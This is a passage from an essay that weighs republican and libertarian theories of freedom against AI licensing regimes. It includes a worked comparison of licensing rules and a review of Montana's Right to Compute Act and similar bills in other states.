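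The premise also allows for cases in which the state has no better means. Nozick would not let anyone violate a right to prevent other violations. Pettit, a consequentialist about freedom, wants the state to promote non-domination overall. If an unchecked regulator were the only way to stop a private developer from gaining unchecked power over everyone else, Pettit would have to weigh one domination against the other. In practice, the claim that there is no other way deserves suspicion, because an official who wants more power can always make it.

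The argument does not show that licensing is wrong in itself. A driving examiner stops people from driving until they pass a test, but he risks his job if he fails a competent driver because he dislikes her politics. Licensing an AI model could work the same way if legislators could write a suitable test.

Getting rid of licences would not necessarily get rid of arbitrary power. Suppose a country has no licences but makes it a crime to train a "recklessly dangerous" model, a term nobody has defined. A prosecutor who can choose which developers to charge may have more power over them than a licensing officer who must follow a checklist.

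A moratorium on training the largest models would remove more options than either of those systems, but no official could favour some applicants over others, so republicans would scrutinise the legislature that imposed it. Both the moratorium and a licence requirement with perfect procedures might still be bad laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a community that regulates every detail of life through known, non-arbitrary rules. Few people would want to live there, so most republicans have reason to put some value on being left alone, as well as on freedom from arbitrary power.

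### A checklist for non-arbitrary regulation

Five questions follow from the definition of domination and the accounts of arbitrary power.

1. Has the authority published criteria clear enough for applicants to tell in advance whether they meet them?
2. Must it give reasons when it refuses?
3. Must it decide by a deadline, and does anything happen if it doesn't?
4. Can the people affected appeal to an independent body that can overturn the decision?
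5. Can an elected legislature amend or end the power?

Published criteria stop an official from deciding at will, but only if they rule out some decisions. A statute that requires the agency to act "in the public interest" has a published criterion, but almost any decision satisfies it.

When an agency explains its decision, the applicant has something to challenge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans want officials to defend their decisions in public, not just announce what their experts have concluded. This is awkward for AI regulators, because a full explanation of why a model is dangerous might teach someone how to misuse it. An agency could give the full reasons to the applicant and the appeal body, and publish only a summary.

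Republican writers say less about deadlines, but a licence requirement makes them essential, because an official can stop a project by doing nothing. Suppose a developer has rented 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each. Every thirty days without a decision costs her about $29 million, and she has nothing to appeal. A deadline helps only if missing it has a consequence, such as automatic approval or a transfer of the case to the appeal body.

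An independent appeal removes the official's impunity. It has to be fast enough to save the project and cheap enough for small developers, since republicans want everyone to have an equal chance to contest a decision. For the same reason, people who think the agency has approved something dangerous need a way to challenge the approval.

The question about the legislature comes from Pettit's control account. Lovett could call an agency non-arbitrary even if nobody could ever change its rules, but the people subject to those rules would not control them. By Pettit's standard, a power that expires unless the legislature renews it is better than one that continues until somebody gathers the votes to repeal it.

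A regime may pass on some questions and fail on others, and the answers tend to depend on each other. For instance, a right of appeal gives little protection if the criteria are so vague that no court could find the agency had broken them.

### Every state keeps some discretion

One objection is that no real government could fully satisfy the checklist. No set of rules covers every case, so officials and judges must use judgement, and legislatures must be able to change the rules. AI makes this worse because a test that worked when the legislature wrote it may be useless for next year's models. If any discretion counts as domination, then every state dominates its citizens, and the republican objection to AI agencies is an objection to all government.

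Republicans answer that discretion is not arbitrary if whoever holds it is accountable for pursuing a publicly known goal by permitted means. Their standard example is the Federal Reserve. Congress lets it set interest rates as it judges best, but few people would say this makes them less free.

The Federal Reserve has two advantages over an AI licensing agency, though. The public can judge whether it is doing its job from inflation and unemployment figures. Nobody can yet measure the probability that a given model will cause a catastrophe, so an AI agency could defend almost any refusal by saying that the risk was too high, and a court would find it hard to disagree. The Federal Reserve also sets interest rates for the whole economy, whereas a licensing agency rules on one applicant at a time.

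Pettit's recent work helps with this last problem by distinguishing discriminatory power, which lets a state treat similar people differently, from discretionary power, which lets it choose what laws to impose on everybody. He would limit discriminatory power through the rule of law and independent courts, and discretionary power through elections and public challenge. For AI, this suggests giving an agency fairly wide discretion to revise its general tests, after public consultation, but very little in deciding whether a particular model has passed. The tests would also have to measure something an outsider can check, such as whether a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, rather than whether it is "unsafe" in general.

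This doesn't remove all discretion, but Pettit doesn't ask for that. To judge whether the law protects people well enough from one another, he asks whether they can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference. A similar test for a licensing agency could be whether an applicant can safely criticise its director in a newspaper while her application is pending.

### Majorities and minorities

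Another objection is that popular control protects only people who agree with the majority. Only a few thousand people build frontier models, while hundreds of millions vote. If voters come to hate AI companies, a democratic legislature could treat those developers as badly as any despot would. A developer whose permit depended on a national referendum would hardly be free just because she could vote in it.

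Pettit agrees that majority rule isn't enough. He wants each citizen to share equally in control, with entrenched rights, independent courts and the freedom to challenge the government in the media and on the streets. He proposes the "tough-luck test" to judge whether people are well enough protected from the state. Suppose the state decides to build a prison near somebody's house. If the system works properly, she has good reason to think that the decision was just bad luck and that the authorities need not have been hostile to her.

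A law that requires the same safety test for every model above a certain size could satisfy the republican objection to arbitrary power. A developer whose model failed would lose a great deal of money, but she could put it down to bad luck because the law applied equally to her competitors. She could hardly do so if the legislature had set the threshold to cover only her company, shortly after she had funded the opposition. A harder case arises when only one company has ever built a model that large, because even a threshold set in good faith will then apply to nobody else.

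The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny worry that if the people are strong enough to control the state, they are also strong enough to do what they like to any individual, and nobody controls them. Republicans would then have replaced domination by the state with domination by the people. Kolodny adds that the people wouldn't even have to act, because they could stop restraining the state and let it attack anyone they disliked.

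Pettit replies that the people are not that kind of agent. A government can make new plans for new situations, but citizens act together only through existing procedures, such as elections and lawsuits. He compares them to drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road. That doesn't mean they could together decide to run down cyclists, since they have no plan for doing that. Similarly, citizens have procedures for checking the government but none for jointly ceasing to check it.

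This is a good answer to the claim that the people as a whole are a master, but it is less reassuring about legislatures. A parliamentary majority can make new plans and write a law in general terms that everyone knows will hurt one group. Pettit relies on courts and entrenched rights to prevent such laws. Whether they would protect AI developers depends on which rights a constitution entrenches, and few constitutions mention computing.

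## Whether the two views really differ

Republicans say that a developer can be unfree even if nobody interferes with her, and that freedom therefore needs a different definition. Ian Carter and the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer agree that unaccountable power makes people less free, but think the ordinary definition already explains why.

Carter expects someone who defines freedom as non-interference and someone who defines it as non-domination to give very similar answers about who is freer than whom, or whether somebody has lost freedom. In 2008 he called this the equivalent-judgements thesis. He treats the link between power and unfreedom as empirical, like the link between a country's electoral system and its political stability, and does not claim that the two definitions mean the same thing.

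If he and Kramer are right, nobody needs republican theory in order to object to a minister with unlimited discretion over AI.

### Counting combinations of actions

*The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* (Carter and Shnayderman 2018) sets out the argument in detail. It starts from the idea that a person's freedom to do something depends on what would happen if she tried. If the police would stop her from joining a march, she is not free to join it, even if she stays at home and never meets a policeman.

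Carter's measure weights each combination of actions by how likely other people are to let a person carry it out if she tries. The philosopher Joel Feinberg compared a person's liberties to railway lines, where one choice leads to a main line with many branches and another to a siding. A slave may be able to go to market or to insult his master, but he probably can't insult his master and then go to market.

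Even a slave with a kind master does badly on this measure, because the master may lose his temper, or die and leave the slave to a crueller heir. Someone with no master doesn't face those dangers, so she is freer.

Skinner's main concern is self-censorship. He argues that people who know they live at somebody's mercy start to avoid whatever might offend that person, without having to be threatened. A tally of punishments would miss this, but Carter's measure captures it by including what would have happened to the people who kept quiet if they had spoken.

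### Two licensing regimes

Suppose a hundred developers each want to do one large training run. Under regime A, officials apply a published rule and refuse ten runs, giving reasons the developers can challenge on appeal. Under regime B, a minister may refuse any run at will, and refuses two. B is better by a simple count, because 98 developers can go ahead instead of 90. A republican prefers A because under B all hundred developers depend on the minister.

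Now suppose a developer may also want to criticise the minister in public, which gives her four possible combinations of actions. The table gives an illustrative probability, averaged over the hundred developers, that the government would leave each combination open if she tried it. The tolerant minister treats critics like everybody else, while the vindictive one refuses 30% of them.

| Combination | Regime A | Regime B, tolerant minister | Regime B, vindictive minister |
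|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model and keep quiet | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Train the model and criticise the minister | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Don't train, and keep quiet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Don't train, and criticise the minister | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | 3.80 | 3.96 | 3.68 |

This much simplified version of Carter's measure shows how his argument works. B still ranks higher if the minister is tolerant, but A ranks higher if the minister is vindictive. The totals are equal if the minister would refuse 18% of critics, so above that figure Carter and the republican both prefer A.

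A comes out ahead at a lower rate of refusal when the minister resents more things. Suppose the developer might also fund the opposition or hire one of the minister's enemies. There are then eight ways of training the model, seven of which would annoy him, and A comes out ahead once he would refuse about 11% of those who annoy him.

Official statistics may not reveal any of this. If every developer has kept quiet, the record under B will show two refusals in a hundred whether the minister is tolerant or vindictive. To estimate what he would do to a critic, one has to look at his legal powers, his temperament and what he would lose by abusing his position. Republicans already look at largely the same facts, which partly explains why the two theories so often agree.

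But the two views disagree when a minister would refuse only 5% of critics. B's total is then 3.93, so Carter's measure favours B, while the republican still prefers A.

### Flattery, and a minister who would never refuse

Pettit objected in 2011 that if freedom depends on how probable interference is, people can make themselves free by flattering the powerful. A developer who keeps praising the minister makes him less likely to refuse her a license, but it seems absurd to say this makes her freer.

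Carter replies that she can train the model and flatter the minister, but she may not be able to train the model without flattering him. Carter measures freedom by the combinations of actions open to a person, so the need to flatter the minister makes her less free. This is a good answer as long as the minister's favour depends on her behaviour. It fails if she has already charmed him so thoroughly that he will approve whatever she does, because every combination is then open to her.

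If no law or court restrains the minister, but his character makes it certain that he will never refuse anyone, Regime B scores 4.00, the same as a country with no licensing, while A still scores 3.80. On Carter's measure, B is then better, and the minister's power takes away nobody's freedom. Pettit and Skinner say the developers are still unfree, however improbable a refusal is, because they train their models only with his permission.

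Kramer accepts the implication. He imagines a gentle giant who could overpower everyone nearby but spends his life foraging and meditating, and says the giant dominates his neighbours without making them less free. Carter and Shnayderman report another reply, that it is highly unrealistic to imagine a dominated person with whom nobody is at all likely to interfere. If such a person existed, she would have no cause for the constant fear that makes domination seem so bad.

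Pettit answers that someone under another's power has two separate grounds for concern. The first is that the holder might use the power, which matters less as that becomes less likely. The second is that the holder has the power, which matters just as much however unlikely he is to use it.

Republicans also care about probability, but whereas Carter asks how likely an official is to refuse given what he is actually like, they ask how likely a refusal would be if he turned hostile. Lovett and Pettit (2019) explain in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that a person is protected to the extent that others would probably fail to interfere with her even if they wanted to. Under regime A, an official who dislikes a qualified developer might have a 5% chance of making an unjustified refusal stand. Under B, the minister's chance is 100%, however well-meaning he is.

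In real politics the saintly minister will eventually leave office. If there is a one-in-twenty chance each year that a vindictive successor takes over, the chance of it happening within ten years is about 40%. Carter's measure can include that danger, so over a long period it will usually move towards the republican judgement, though for a different reason. The two theories still disagree about the imaginary minister who lives and governs for ever. In that case republicans rely on an intuition about living by someone else's permission, and a reader who does not share it has little reason to give up the ordinary definition.

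### Goldwater on actual interference

Carter and Kramer concede that a slave might escape actual interference, and instead rely on what would probably happen. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, thinks they concede too much.

Goldwater begins with a prisoner who sits still in his cell. The walls restrict him for his whole sentence, not only when he pushes against them. Otherwise, he could free himself by not moving. Similarly, a law against something restricts people's freedom all the time, not only when the police arrest them. Goldwater concludes that interference can be a lasting condition as well as an event.

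He then asks whether a kind master would let his slave take a job elsewhere, stop the sale of his own children, or cease to be a slave. If the master agrees to everything, the man is no longer a slave, and if he refuses anything, he interferes. The law of slavery also restricts the man whatever his master says, just as murder stays illegal when a Mafia boss permits it. Similarly, the marriage law of Nora's time denies her choices that Torvald's affection can't restore, such as owning property. So the example Pettit relies on, a slave who suffers no interference, is impossible.

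This argument is persuasive about slavery and about Nora. It also improves on simply counting refusals. Laws A and B both forbid all hundred developers to train a model without permission, so on Goldwater's view each law interferes with all of them, including those who get permits. Libertarians have said much the same about having to ask permission.

But his argument does not explain why B is worse than A, and a republican can repair the example by removing the licence requirement. Suppose that anyone may train a model, but a statute lets a minister stop any run, at any time and for any reason. He has never used this power, so no law currently forbids anybody's run. Goldwater says that a prisoner is free if the guards surrounding him choose to let him go, which suggests that the developers are free too. But he also says, in reply to Skinner, that being subject to another person's will is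 itself a lasting state of interference. If that is right, the developers are unfree before the minister does anything, and Goldwater has reached Pettit's conclusion by widening the meaning of "interference".

The two views still differ over whether the source of a law affects how free people are under it. Goldwater compares a democracy and a dictatorship with identical traffic laws and says we can't simply assume that drivers are freer in the democracy. A republican would say they are. The same disagreement would arise over two countries that apply the same safety test to AI models, one by statute and the other by decree.

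### Whether anyone could be free from domination

If an unlikely interference can make someone unfree, it is hard to say which possible interferences do not. Simpson's worry about the people as a whole is one case of this more general problem. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) illustrates it with three masters and a slave. No master is strong enough to control the slave alone, but any two can do it together. When one is eager to interfere and the other two are kind, the slave plainly depends on those two. Even when all three are kind, he has reason to keep them happy, and only their goodwill protects him. Republicans refuse to count goodwill as protection, so they must say that he is still dominated.

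The same reasoning applies to anyone who lives among other people, even a president. Some group near her could overpower her by joining forces, and only its members' self-restraint prevents this. If this counts as domination, nobody has ever been free or ever will be.

Kramer similarly argues that a constitution can make it unlikely, but never impossible, that a gang will seize the government. Carter and Shnayderman argue that republicans who think the mere possibility of such a takeover makes people unfree must therefore say that nobody is free, even in a perfect republic. If they count only what is reasonably likely, they seem to have accepted Carter's view.

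Lovett and Pettit answer with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her together. But even if two of them want to, they can't do it until each knows the other is willing and they have planned when and where to meet. Asking around is risky in a decent society. Until those conditions hold, the neighbours might acquire power over her, but they don't yet have it.

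White people in a café in the early twentieth-century American South dominate a Black customer who walks in, even if they let him drink his coffee in peace. Each knows that the others will back him if he tells the customer to leave. Good government can break up this kind of power by making it harder for people to count on one another's support.

In his reply to Kolodny, Pettit distinguishes what an existing agent can do from the mere possibility that such an agent might come to exist. A minister who already has the legal power to stop training runs dominates developers. If parliament might give him that power next year, he does not dominate developers yet, though they have reason to worry in proportion to how likely it is.

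Kolodny replied that the neighbours' ignorance of each other's wishes is hardly an external constraint on them, and that people tend to find out what they could do together. Pettit accepts that they may find out, but says this makes domination likely in the future and does not mean it already exists.

His distinction keeps republican freedom possible, but it makes a great deal depend on a small difference. Suppose three companies rent out all the large clusters, and any one of them could meet a developer's needs. They can shut her out only by acting together. If they share a blacklist and each expects the others to honour it, they dominate her. If they have no blacklist but could agree on one in an afternoon, they don't dominate her, though she has almost as much reason to avoid offending them. Lovett and Pettit accept this kind of result. They say that the slave in Simpson's example may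 have good reason to fear his masters before they have any joint power over him, because they could so easily acquire it. Carter would say that this fear depends on probability.

Other republicans define domination differently. Dorothea Gädeke holds that it is a power that social structures give to some people over others, which would exclude muggers who pair up by chance. In *Replies*, Kolodny discusses Elena Icardi's objection that his criticisms don't apply to this version. Kolodny himself proposes worrying less about being subject to another's will and more about being ranked as someone's inferior. Pettit finds this too weak, because it implies that Nora's problem would be solved if Torvald merely regretted his legal power and declined to use it.

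Simpson concludes that institutions alone can never make people free, and that everyone depends partly on other people's civic virtue. This is hard to deny for a licensing agency, because an appeal court protects developers only if enough judges are honest and enough officials obey their rulings.

### Palmer on the liberal tradition

Tom Palmer of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputes the history behind the republican view. In his Cato Unbound essay, he points to a tradition of "liberal republicanism" that already defined liberty as not being subject to the arbitrary will of others. Its followers agree that a tyrant's subjects are unfree even if he leaves them alone. If Palmer is right, a libertarian can condemn an unaccountable AI minister on libertarian grounds.

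Pettit answered in Cato Unbound's *Palmer on Republicanism* (2010) that he was happy to accept this definition of liberty. His opponents were the later writers, influenced by William Paley, who defined liberty as the absence of interference.

The history partly supports each of them. Pettit, following Skinner, notes that republicans were never the only people who understood freedom as independence from another's will. According to Hammersley, in *Liberty as Independence*, that idea gave way to freedom from restraint at the end of the eighteenth century, perhaps partly because radicals had used it to demand votes and military training for ordinary men. By 1884 Herbert Spencer, whom many libertarians admire, was measuring a citizen's liberty by how few restraints the government imposed, whether or not the citizen had helped choose it. So libertarians can draw on a part of the liberal tradition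 that put arbitrary power at the centre, though not all of the tradition did.

Palmer's sharper charge is that Pettit's theory is a disguised form of Berlin's positive liberty. If state interference that serves people's interests does not make them less free, somebody has to decide what those interests are. Palmer expects officials to decide, and to overrule anyone who disagrees. Pettit replied in Cato Unbound that he had always meant people's interests as they themselves judge them, and that interference leaves their freedom intact only if they can stop it. But he conceded that, while one person can control how another interferes with her, people's collective control over a government that interferes with everybody does not give any one of them that kind of control.

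Harbour (2012), in *Non-domination and pure negative liberty*, finds a related difficulty in Pettit's reply to Carter and Kramer. The reply implies either that domination does not limit the freedom of someone who thinks it serves her best interests, or that people can be forced to be free, which Pettit wants to deny. But Harbour thinks Carter and Kramer's theory also misses part of what a dominated person loses.

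Under regime A, the concession means that the ten developers whose runs officials refused can't be told that they really refused themselves. Pettit's later work, with equal shares of control and the tough-luck test, offers them a more modest reason to think that nobody singled them out. That may be enough to make the refusals legitimate, but it is less clear that the developers are as free as before. Carter's measure, which counts the ten refusals as a loss of freedom, seems more natural here.

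### What difference remains for institutions

Carter and the republicans will usually condemn the same agencies, because officials who answer to nobody are more likely to abuse their power, but they would investigate an agency differently. Someone using Carter's measure would check how often the agency refuses, whom it refuses, and what happens to its critics. A republican can start by reading the statute. For example, after the US government withdrew its June 2026 order against Anthropic, the number of restrictions in force would fall by one, but a republican would ask whether officials could issue another.

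The two views may also favour different remedies. Replacing a vindictive minister with a tolerant one improves regime B on Carter's measure, and may be much easier than passing a new law. Republicans would welcome the new minister but would still want the law changed. Changing the law is safer when nobody can predict who will hold the office in ten years, which is normally the case.

Carter's measure is more useful when fair procedures restrict a great deal. Suppose the published rule in regime A became so strict that officials refused sixty runs in a hundred. A's total would fall to 2.80, while regime B would score 2.98 even if the minister refused every critic. Equal weights make this result too favourable to B, since the freedom to criticise a minister matters more than most freedoms. But sixty refusals are still a real loss of freedom, and a republican who looked only for arbitrary power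 would miss it.

A libertarian who believes that developers have a right to train their models will reject both regimes, whichever comes out ahead on Carter's measure.

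## Right-to-compute laws

Montana put a version of that right into statute in April 2025, the first US state to do so according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The Right to Compute Act, Senate Bill 212, passed the state Senate by 50 votes to 0 and the House by 61 to 38, with only three House Democrats in favour. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April, as Olness and Dietrich (2025), in *2025 Capitol Tracker*, record. The Frontier Institute, a free-market group in Montana, had a hand in drafting it, according to Palmetto Promise Institute's *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?*

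### The text of Montana's Act

The findings in the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) base the right on two clauses of the state constitution, on property and freedom of expression. In the legislature's view, these clauses also embody a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. But Montana's courts decide what the constitution means, and if they disagree, the right is only a statute that a later legislature can repeal by an ordinary vote. It is codified in a chapter on state agency actions affecting private property, next to other protections for owners (Montana Code Annotated, *Right to compute*, 2025).

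The main clause requires any government action that restricts the private ownership or use of computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is very nearly the test that US courts call strict scrutiny, which they normally apply to laws that restrict fundamental rights, such as censorship laws. They uphold most business regulation as long as the legislature could have had some reasonable purpose. Under the Act, a Montana agency that wants to restrict computing has to prove that the restriction is necessary, whereas previously a developer challenging it had to prove that it was irrational.

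A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The Act lists four examples:

- making AI-controlled critical infrastructure adopt a risk-management policy
- dealing with deception and fraud
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing or ending nuisances caused by data centres

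The list is open, so a court could add others. It doesn't mention weapons or AI systems that escape control. But the preamble acknowledges that industry leaders see a high risk to public health and safety in some uses of powerful computers, and a lawyer defending a safety rule would quote that.

"Computational resources" are any tools or systems, digital or analog, that help people to compute, store, send or use information. This definition covers a data centre, a phone, a traffic sensor and, read literally, a paper notebook. A city rule against texting while driving would have to pass the strict test. It would pass easily, but a school's ban on phones might not. Judges who have to apply the test to almost everything may start to apply it loosely, which would weaken it for AI as well.

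The definition of "government actions" fits AI licensing closely. It includes any law, rule, condition, test, permit or administrative practice that restricts the common or intended use of computational resources by their owner or the owner's invitees.

Two phrases in the Act are open to dispute. The main clause describes the restrictions as infringing citizens' rights to property and free expression, so a city could claim that the Act covers only restrictions that would infringe those rights anyway. The Act would then add little, but its findings contain no such limit, which favours the wider reading. The more sensible reading of the other phrase, "for lawful purposes", is that it covers purposes that would be lawful without the restriction, such as training a translation model but not preparing a fraud. An agency that forbade unlicensed training might argue that such training could never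 have a lawful purpose, but every restriction makes something unlawful, so this argument would defeat the whole Act.

### What the Act leaves alone

The Act binds the state, its counties and its cities, but not the federal government. One of its clauses leaves federal law in place, as the US Constitution would require even without it. The Act would not help a Montana company that needs a federal export licence, or a developer that received a federal order like the one against Anthropic in June 2026.

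The Act also does not bind private companies, so a developer has no claim under it if a cloud provider cuts her off without giving a reason. It might even protect the provider. If Montana required cloud companies to give customers reasons and a chance to appeal before cutting them off, that rule would restrict how the companies use chips they own, so they could demand that the state justify it under the strict test.

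The Act only weakly constrains the legislature. Its definition of government actions includes state laws, but a later legislature could exempt a licensing statute from the Act. A developer challenging the statute would then have to persuade the courts that the constitution itself protects the right.

The legislature did impose one duty on companies. Anyone who uses an AI system to control critical infrastructure must develop a reasonable risk-management policy after deploying it. An earlier version was stricter, and the title printed at the end of the enrolled bill, the final text from both chambers, shows "shutdown capabilities" struck out and replaced with "a risk management policy". Some later accounts still describe the dropped version. The Mackinac Center (2026), a free-market think tank in Michigan, says the law requires a shutdown mechanism that returns control to humans and an annual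 review, but neither is in the enrolled text. The headline in Olness and Dietrich's tracker also still mentions shutdowns. The mistake makes the Act look like a compromise between freedom and safety, but its only safety duty is to write a policy, with no penalty for failing to do so and no agency assigned to review it.

### Copies and variants in other states

The *Right to Compute Act* is a model bill for other states from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts legislation for conservative state legislators. Its wording is nearly the same as that of Montana's law, but it omits the duty to write a risk-management policy. Its findings base the right to compute on property rights alone, though the main clause still mentions free expression. The findings include a blank where each state can cite the relevant articles of its constitution.

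New Hampshire legislators tried two approaches. One was a constitutional amendment which, according to LegiScan's *Relating to the right to compute* (2026), provided that individuals' right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". The amendment's title included no test for restricting the right and no exceptions. That is about as close as any legislator has come to the libertarian objection, although courts usually read exceptions into rights worded this way. The amendment would also have bound later legislatures. The House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026.

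The other route was an ordinary bill, HB 1124. *Relative to the right to compute* (New Hampshire General Court, 2026) bases the right on privacy as well as property and free expression. It also avoids the ambiguity in Montana's main clause by forbidding the state to restrict computing "or otherwise infringe" those rights unless its action passes the test. A House committee backed the bill 15–0, and the House passed it on 11 March. According to the General Court's docket, the Senate sent it to interim study on 14 May instead of passing it, after a 5–0 committee vote.

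The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, HB 392, targets AI regulation more directly. It names permit requirements and protects the "development" and "deployment" of computational resources as well as their use. But it binds only local governments and state agencies. Fleeson (2025), in *H.B. 392 Bill Analysis*, written for the legislature's research service, notes that the definition of a state agency excludes the General Assembly. The bill would therefore not prevent the legislature from later enacting a licensing law.

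A House committee amended the Ohio bill in ways that could affect safety rules. As introduced, the bill counted "preventing and remediating" nuisances from data centres as a compelling interest. The amended version mentions only remediating them, so an agency might have to wait until a nuisance exists to act. Ohio's list of compelling interests also lacks Montana's statement that other interests may qualify, which makes it easier to argue that a risk missing from the list doesn't count. The committee reported the bill on 10 June 2026, and FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025) shows no floor vote after that.

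South Carolina's bill, H. 4657, the *Right to Compute Act* (South Carolina General Assembly, 2025), follows Montana's law almost word for word. Legislators in Ohio and South Carolina both kept the Montana law's reference to an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard for AI, evidently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001. The South Carolina bill went to a House committee in January 2026, the last action on record. Bills that did not pass before the session ended must be filed again, according to the South Carolina Association of Counties (2026). As of early December 2026, Montana's Act appears to be the only law of its kind in force.

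### Data centres in Montana

So far, disputes over Montana's Right to Compute Act have concerned data centres rather than AI models. In August 2025 Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data centre at Broadview, in Yellowstone County. More than 7,000 people signed a petition to require two-thirds of the county's voters to approve any such project. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) reports that the Act left county officials unsure whether they could regulate the development. "We don't know what we have the power to do," said Mark Morse, the commission's chair.

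The petition faced another obstacle besides the Act. Drew (2026), in *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation*, explains that the county's attorneys doubted the petition because of a Montana Supreme Court ruling on wind farms, which held that a citizens' initiative had exceeded a county's zoning powers. Republicans have a different reason to doubt the petition, because voters would decide on each project without criteria, without giving reasons and with no appeal.

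Other local governments went ahead despite the Act. In July 2026 Missoula County imposed a one-year moratorium on building or expanding data centres, after an Idaho company proposed one of up to 29 megawatts at an old mill. To meet a state requirement that it identify an emergency, the county cited noise, heat, air quality, water and energy use. A county attorney said the county could not prohibit data centres permanently, according to the Flathead Beacon. In November the commissioners accepted an impact study and told staff to draft new zoning rules (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations*). Butte-Silver Bow's commissioners voted in September to have a temporary moratorium drafted (Thompson, 2026, *Butte-Silver Bow County commission votes to pursue temporary moratorium on data centers*).

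The city of Missoula went further in October, when its council amended the zoning code. *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula* (Volheim, 2026) reports that the change came the month before the first lawsuit over it. A local company, CubCloud AI, sued on 4 November because the amendment prevents it from expanding. *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026) reports that the Arizona-based Goldwater Institute represents the company. It argues that the city has no compelling interest and that a blanket restriction is not narrowly tailored to problems such as noise, light and pollution.

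The city can point to the Act's listed interest in preventing nuisances, but heavy use of electricity may not qualify. A nuisance at common law is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with a neighbour's land or with a right of the public. CubCloud seems to have the better argument on tailoring. If the problem is noise, the city could set a noise limit at the property line, and a quiet data centre would comply. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on this case or any other under the Act, so predictions about AI rules have to rely on the text and on how courts usually apply strict scrutiny.

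### Three imagined rules for AI training

Suppose a Montana agency wants to regulate training runs above some very large size and considers three possible rules.

A registration duty requires a developer to send the agency her name, the site and the starting date. She could argue that this is a condition on using her chips, and the agency could answer that a form she may file after she starts doesn't restrict anything. If a court applied the strict test anyway, the agency would have to explain why it needs the register. It couldn't justify the register by saying the information might turn out to be useful, but needing to know whom to call when someone steals a model would probably be enough, since it is hard to think of a less burdensome way to find out.

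A licence requirement forbids the training run until the agency approves it under a published safety test, with a deadline, written reasons and an appeal. The Act clearly applies, because the definition includes both permits and tests. Preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest, though it isn't on the Act's list. The agency will have more difficulty showing that the licence is necessary. The developer will propose less restrictive means, such as registration, liability, or a test after training but before release. The agency can reply, as Sastry and colleagues do, that a test before release may come too late. But it has to demonstrate a danger that nobody can yet measure, and explain what a Montana licence would achieve if the developer can rent chips in Wyoming. The requirement could well fail, although a judge might uphold it after a serious accident during training.

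A discretionary permit lets the agency's director refuse any run he thinks contrary to the public interest, without giving reasons or allowing an appeal. It would almost certainly fail in court for being too broad, because a power to stop any run for any reason is not narrowly tailored. If he could refuse only runs that train models on the genomes of dangerous viruses, the agency might show that the danger is grave, that the rule affects very few developers, and that the science changes too fast for any written test. A court might then uphold the power, even though the director could still approve his friends and refuse his critics.

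The law's effect depends largely on whether each refusal counts as a separate government action. The definition covers permits and practices that a government body has "enacted", a word that fits a general rule better than a single decision. If courts reviewed each refusal under the strict test, the director could no longer act with impunity.

The two objections give different answers from the Act.

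| Rule | Montana's Act | Libertarian objection | Republican objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration duty | Probably allowed | Applies, because the state punishes a peaceful developer for not filing | Does not apply |
| Licence with a published test and an appeal | Doubtful | Applies, unless the run itself gravely endangers others | Does not apply |
| Discretionary permit for any large run | Almost certainly struck down | Applies | Applies |
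| Discretionary permit for virus models only | Possibly upheld | May not apply, because of the danger | Applies |

### Less than a libertarian ban

The Act gives libertarians less than they want, because it allows any restriction the government can justify, even if the developer isn't violating anyone's rights. An "interest of the highest order in protecting the public" might include protecting the electricity supply from a customer who pays for all the power she uses. The Act's examples are closer to the libertarian view than its test is, since libertarians already accept that the state may act against fraud, and most would accept action against a real nuisance.

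Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* describes the Act as building on Montana's earlier law on cryptocurrency mining, which has a more libertarian form. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025), a local government may not keep a mining business out of an industrial zone or subject it to requirements that data centres don't face. A city that breaks these rules can't defend itself by proving a compelling interest. Such a flat prohibition is workable because the mining law covers only a few specific kinds of local rule, whereas the Act covers almost every restriction on computing.

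The Act also leaves open how grave a risk must be before the state may forbid it, a question that troubled Nozick. Judges have to answer it case by case. A libertarian may still prefer this to letting an agency decide, because a judge must start from the presumption that people are free to compute.

### A ground of challenge without a test for discretion

Republicans should welcome the part of the Act that lets a developer challenge a restriction in court, where the government must defend it publicly with evidence and may lose. This chance to contest restrictions makes officials less able to act with impunity.

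The Act lets someone who owns or uses computers challenge a rule as too strict, but it gives no claim to a neighbour who thinks the rule is too weak. It also transfers decisions from elected councils to judges, who have to decide which interests are compelling. The legislature can correct the judges' decisions as long as the right is only statutory, but if courts find the right in the constitution, correcting them would take a constitutional amendment.

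A court applying the strict test asks how much a rule restricts and whether the government has a good enough reason, but not how much freedom the rule gives an official to choose among applicants. It may well strike down Missoula's zoning rule, a general rule made by an elected council, which republicans might find unwise but have no obvious reason to call arbitrary. Yet it may well uphold the permit for virus models, which makes each applicant depend on one director's discretion.

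A legislature could close this gap by forbidding permit requirements for computing unless they include published criteria, written reasons, a deadline and an appeal. Neither Montana's Act nor the bills modelled on it contain such a clause.

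## Code as speech and licences as prior restraint

US courts already enforce something like the clause missing from Montana's Act, but only for speech. Under the First Amendment, a government that requires people to get permission to speak must limit the grounds on which an official can refuse, and must usually ensure that a court can review a refusal quickly. AI developers can rely on this rule only if what they want to do counts as speech.

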